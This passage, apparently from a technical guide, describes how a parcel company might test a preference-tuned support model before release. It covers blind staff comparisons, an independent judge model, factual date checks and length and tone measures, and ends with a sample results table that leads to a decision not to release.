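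In a direct comparison, the repaired 240-pair model beat the 89-pair model 48% of the time, so the judge detected no gain from the extra pairs. Qian acknowledges that nobody has confirmed that people share the judge's preferences. The experiment does support setting length limits before training, because Qian's limits rejected the collapsed model before anyone compared its essays.

### The release check

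Before the parcel company lets its small model answer customers, it should decide which results would stop the release, then compare the small model with the starting model on new emails. Four kinds of test cover the failures described so far.

In a **blind human comparison**, support staff see both models' replies to 200 emails, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. They pick the better reply or call a tie, and also say whether they would send each one. Asking whether they would send each reply would have revealed the decline in the HRLAIF study. If staff really prefer the tuned model 60% of the time, 200 comparisons have about an 80% chance of detecting that preference, by a standard calculation. Qian's more cautious estimate is 300 comparisons.

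The company also has to decide how to count ties. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a trained model won 63.3% of comparisons with its starting model and lost 13.3%, by majority vote of four model judges. By majority vote of human raters, it won 50.7% and lost 8.7%. The human result is 12.6 points lower if only wins count, but about 4 points lower (71% against 75%) if each tie counts as half a win.

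**The unrelated judge** should be a model from a different family than both GPT-3.5 and the small model. It can mark thousands of replies, but the company should first compare its verdicts with the staff's on the 200 emails. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four judges favoured certain lengths and the other didn't. Measuring only agreement with people can hide such differences. If GPT-3.5 prefers the tuned model 80% of the time while the staff and the unrelated judge both prefer it about 60% of the time, much of GPT-3.5's preference is probably for its own style.

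**Factual tests.** A script can compare the dates in 1,000 replies with the tracking records. Some emails should have no tracking record, to test whether the model invents a date, and some should contain a false claim, such as "you've lost my parcel". Preference training can make a model more likely to accept such claims. This happened with the Qwen pairs described earlier, but Blank and colleagues saw almost no increase with pairs from two OLMo 2 models.

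**Length and tone before and after.** The company should use the same emails to compare the original and tuned models on typical length, how often they apologise when nothing has gone wrong, and how often they write "will" when the record gives only an estimate. A change isn't always a fault, and correcting it can lower performance. *Olmo 3* reports controlling length during DPO and accepting somewhat lower performance in return for shorter, more usable answers.

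Suppose the parcel company gets these results:

| Test | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff preference, ties counted as half (200 emails) | 36% | 64% |
| Replies staff would send (200 emails) | 83% | 79% |
| Unrelated judge's preference (1,000 emails) | 33% | 67% |
| Replies with a wrong date (1,000 emails) | 2% | 6% |
| Median length | 14 words | 23 words |
| Needless apologies | 3% | 22% |

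Staff and the unrelated judge both prefer the tuned model, but the company shouldn't release it, because the number of wrong dates rose from 20 to 60. That rise is almost certainly not due to chance, and each wrong date could leave a customer waiting at home for a parcel that doesn't come. The number of replies that staff would send also fell slightly, though that could be chance.

The company should look for training pairs in which the chosen reply has a wrong date, correct them with the script, and retrain from the starting model. It should then repeat the tests on new emails, so that it doesn't tune the model to the old ones.
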